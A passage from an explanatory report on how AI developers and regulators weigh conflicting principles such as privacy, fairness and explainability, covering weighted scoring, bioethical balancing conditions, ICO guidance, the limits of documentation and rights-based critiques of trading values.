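| System A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| System B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

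B wins if the three principles have equal weights, but A wins if explanation counts for half. If *w* is the weight of explanation and the other two principles share the rest equally, A scores 0.5 + 0.4*w* and B scores 0.75 − 0.25*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is about 0.38, so raising the weight of explanation from 33% to 39% reverses the result. The method provides no way to determine which weight is right, and choosing equal weights is also a value judgement, although it looks neutral.

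The result also depends on how the team scores each option. If the team had measured privacy on a scale that gave A 0.6 instead of 0.4, A would win even with equal weights, by 0.70 to 0.67. Because a high score on one principle can make up for a low score on another, A would still win under the second set of weights if its privacy score were only 0.2. A minimum score for each principle would prevent this, but someone has to set the minimum.

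A team can use the ranking more modestly, to discard bad options. *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* applies three ideas from decision theory for this purpose. The team discards a design if another is at least as good on every principle and better on at least one. It also discards a design if another scores higher under every weighting that reasonable people might accept. It keeps every design that no other beats in either way. Suppose reasonable weights for explanation run from 20% to 50%, with the other two principles again sharing the rest. A system C with scores of 0.55, 0.5 and 0.5 would then always score lower than B, so the team could discard it. A and B would both remain, and the team would still have to choose between them.

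**The balancing conditions of bioethics** ask for reasons instead of numbers. Medical ethicists have long worked with four principles: respect for people's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. To override a principle, they require six conditions. The conditions can be tried out on the firm that wants to record job applicants' ethnicity, at some cost to their privacy, to test its hiring tool for bias:

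1. The reason for putting fairness first must be stronger than the reason for putting privacy first. Evidence that the tool may be rejecting minority applicants would help.
2. The plan must have a realistic chance of success. If only 50 of 200 minority applicants are likely to answer, it may not.
3. There must be no morally better alternative, such as a test with invented applications that would find the same bias.
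4. The firm must infringe privacy as little as possible, for example by asking only a sample of applicants and only about ethnicity.
5. It must limit the harm, for instance by storing the answers separately and deleting them afterwards.
6. It must treat everyone affected impartially. This is awkward here, because the applicants who answer take the risk and later applicants get most of the benefit.

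Conditions 3 to 5 resemble those in Article 4a of the AI Act. Unlike a weighted total, they require a team to look for a less harmful design before it accepts a loss.

But two careful teams can still reach opposite conclusions. In the invented example of the face-matching system, version A made fewer errors overall, while version B made fewer errors among the minority. A team that wants to minimise total harm would justify version A under the first condition, while a team that puts the worst-off first would justify version B. Doctors can fall back on a shared aim, a long professional tradition and bodies that hold them to account, but AI developers have much less of this.

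The paper recommends combining the methods by looking for conflicts at the start, setting priorities with whichever method suits the case, and then justifying and documenting the result. This is sensible, although the paper does not test the combination on a real project. It would also take time, which the developers in the interview studies said they lacked.

### What regulators ask for

The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published advice on this subject in 2019. Two of its staff, Binns and Gallo, gave the example of a system that becomes more accurate with more data but erodes people's privacy. Inside Privacy's *ICO publishes blog post on AI and trade-offs between data protection principles* summarises the steps that the ICO recommended:

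1. Identify and assess existing and possible trade-offs.
2. Look for technical ways to reduce them.
3. Set clear criteria and say who is accountable, with an independent approval process.
4. Explain the trade-offs to the people whose data the system uses, or to those who review its results.
5. Keep reviewing them.

The ICO later included this approach in its main guidance on AI. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, an organisation should keep detailed evidence of how it assessed a trade-off, including the risks to individuals, how it reached its decision and how the decision fits its appetite for risk. Mathematical techniques such as differential privacy can help, but the organisation still has to justify the balance it chooses. In March 2023, a revised version, *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023), added material on trade-offs in evaluating fairness.

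This goes further than the EU expert group's advice to acknowledge and document trade-offs, because it calls for independent approval and an explanation to the people concerned. But neither gives a method for setting the priorities.

The guidance is not binding in itself. The ICO's *About this guidance* describes it as good practice and an interpretation of the law, not a statutory code. But regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). Later that month the ICO (2026) listed the code among its tasks for the coming year.

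In addition to the assessment under the GDPR, the EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights in general, so one document covers both privacy and discrimination. Only five of the 26 privacy professionals had carried out such an assessment by early 2025. One of them foresaw that deployers, who must write the assessment, might lack the power to make a large provider change the system.

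### Does documentation change decisions?

There is little direct evidence that using a form changes what practitioners decide. Most of the research relies on interviews and surveys, and only two of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues used controlled experiments. An interview can show that people found a form useful, but not what they would have decided without it.

Practitioners said a Google design guide showed them customer risks they had overlooked. Some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets, though this does not necessarily reward better decisions. The British adviser's readiness to stop a project suggests that an assessment can affect the outcome if its writer has the authority to act.

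Practitioners in several studies feared that documentation was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Several of the 26 privacy professionals said that the assessment tended to be an afterthought, done when the design was already hard to change. Twelve had no explicit standard for telling a good assessment from a bad one, and one said that finished assessments were put aside and forgotten. Wairimu and colleagues conclude that a late assessment may do little more than record decisions others have already made.

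Publishing assessments could put some pressure on those decisions, but it is uncommon. Of the 21 professionals who discussed publication, ten said organisations did not publish their assessments and five said they did. Some feared that publishing would expose confidential details or help attackers. An unpublished assessment can still help a regulator who investigates later, because it shows who knew what and when.

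The setting probably matters more than the form of the measure. Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, reviewed 21 studies of public bodies and found that similar measures succeeded in some places and failed in others. The outcome depended on how well a measure fitted into the organisation, the balance between power and expertise, and the relationship between trust and transparency. Amsterdam, for instance, documented Smart Check at length, but the project ended because the pilot was disappointing and an alderman was willing to stop it.

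### Can a score stand in for a value?

In 2022, Datta and colleagues criticised the whole practice of measuring principles and balancing them against each other. They argued that the mathematical definitions of privacy, fairness and transparency are poor stand-ins for the values themselves. A company can then satisfy the definitions and believe it has respected the values.

Several measures in earlier sections show this. An explanation can be perfectly stable and still useless. A model can meet a strict privacy limit even if nobody agreed to the use of their data. Amsterdam's measure of fairness could have hidden a higher risk for innocent non-Dutch applicants. If the 0.4 and 0.8 for privacy in the ranking example came from measures like these, a precise total would only hide their flaws.

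One argument for measuring values is that unmeasured ones are easier to ignore. Before the Dutch statistics office counted whom DUO had selected for checks, DUO could simply say that its risk profile did not use migration background. The counts did not capture everything that was unfair about the checks, but DUO could no longer sustain its denial. Measurement can reveal a problem, even though a good score does not prove that there is none.

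This is a better argument for measurement than for trading one score against another. It also depends on people choosing the measure honestly. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair. Choosing the measure before seeing the results, and asking the people affected whether it reflects their complaint, would make that harder.

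### Are some rights beyond trading?

A second criticism is that rights exist to stop this kind of calculation. If a person has a right not to suffer discrimination, it should not matter that violating it would make a model 5% more accurate. Similarly, one of the American privacy professionals said that the harms and benefits of using data fall on different people, so nobody can properly compare them. A weighted total still compares them, and lets a gain for the company cancel out a loss for someone outside it.

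Defenders of balancing can answer that most of the rights at issue are not absolute. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on privacy and data protection if they are necessary and proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. Rights also sometimes conflict with each other, as CK's right to an explanation did with other customers' privacy. A court that refused to weigh the two would in effect have decided against CK. The ICO's *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* calls "zero tolerance" of risks to people's rights unrealistic, but says organisations must comply with data protection law in every case.

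The two positions are closer than they look, because both can accept a minimum that must be met whatever the gains elsewhere, with balancing allowed only above it. In the ranking example, a system that breaks privacy law would drop out before anyone added up the scores. The remaining dispute is over how high the minimum should be, and critics have reason to fear that developers will set it low.

*Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* proposes a way for public bodies to settle that dispute. On its account, some values have no common scale, so no formula can rank them. When fundamental democratic values conflict, it recommends a fair procedure in which the body publishes its reasons, includes the people affected, considers only relevant reasons and allows appeals. The paper applies this approach to a decision-support system at the Swedish Public Employment Service.

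A fair procedure gives people who lose the argument a reason to accept the result, which a weighted total cannot do. But a flaw in any one part limits how fair the whole procedure is. Amsterdam included benefit recipients through its Participation Council, but the council could not stop the project. In most of the organisations that the privacy professionals described, nobody consults the people affected.
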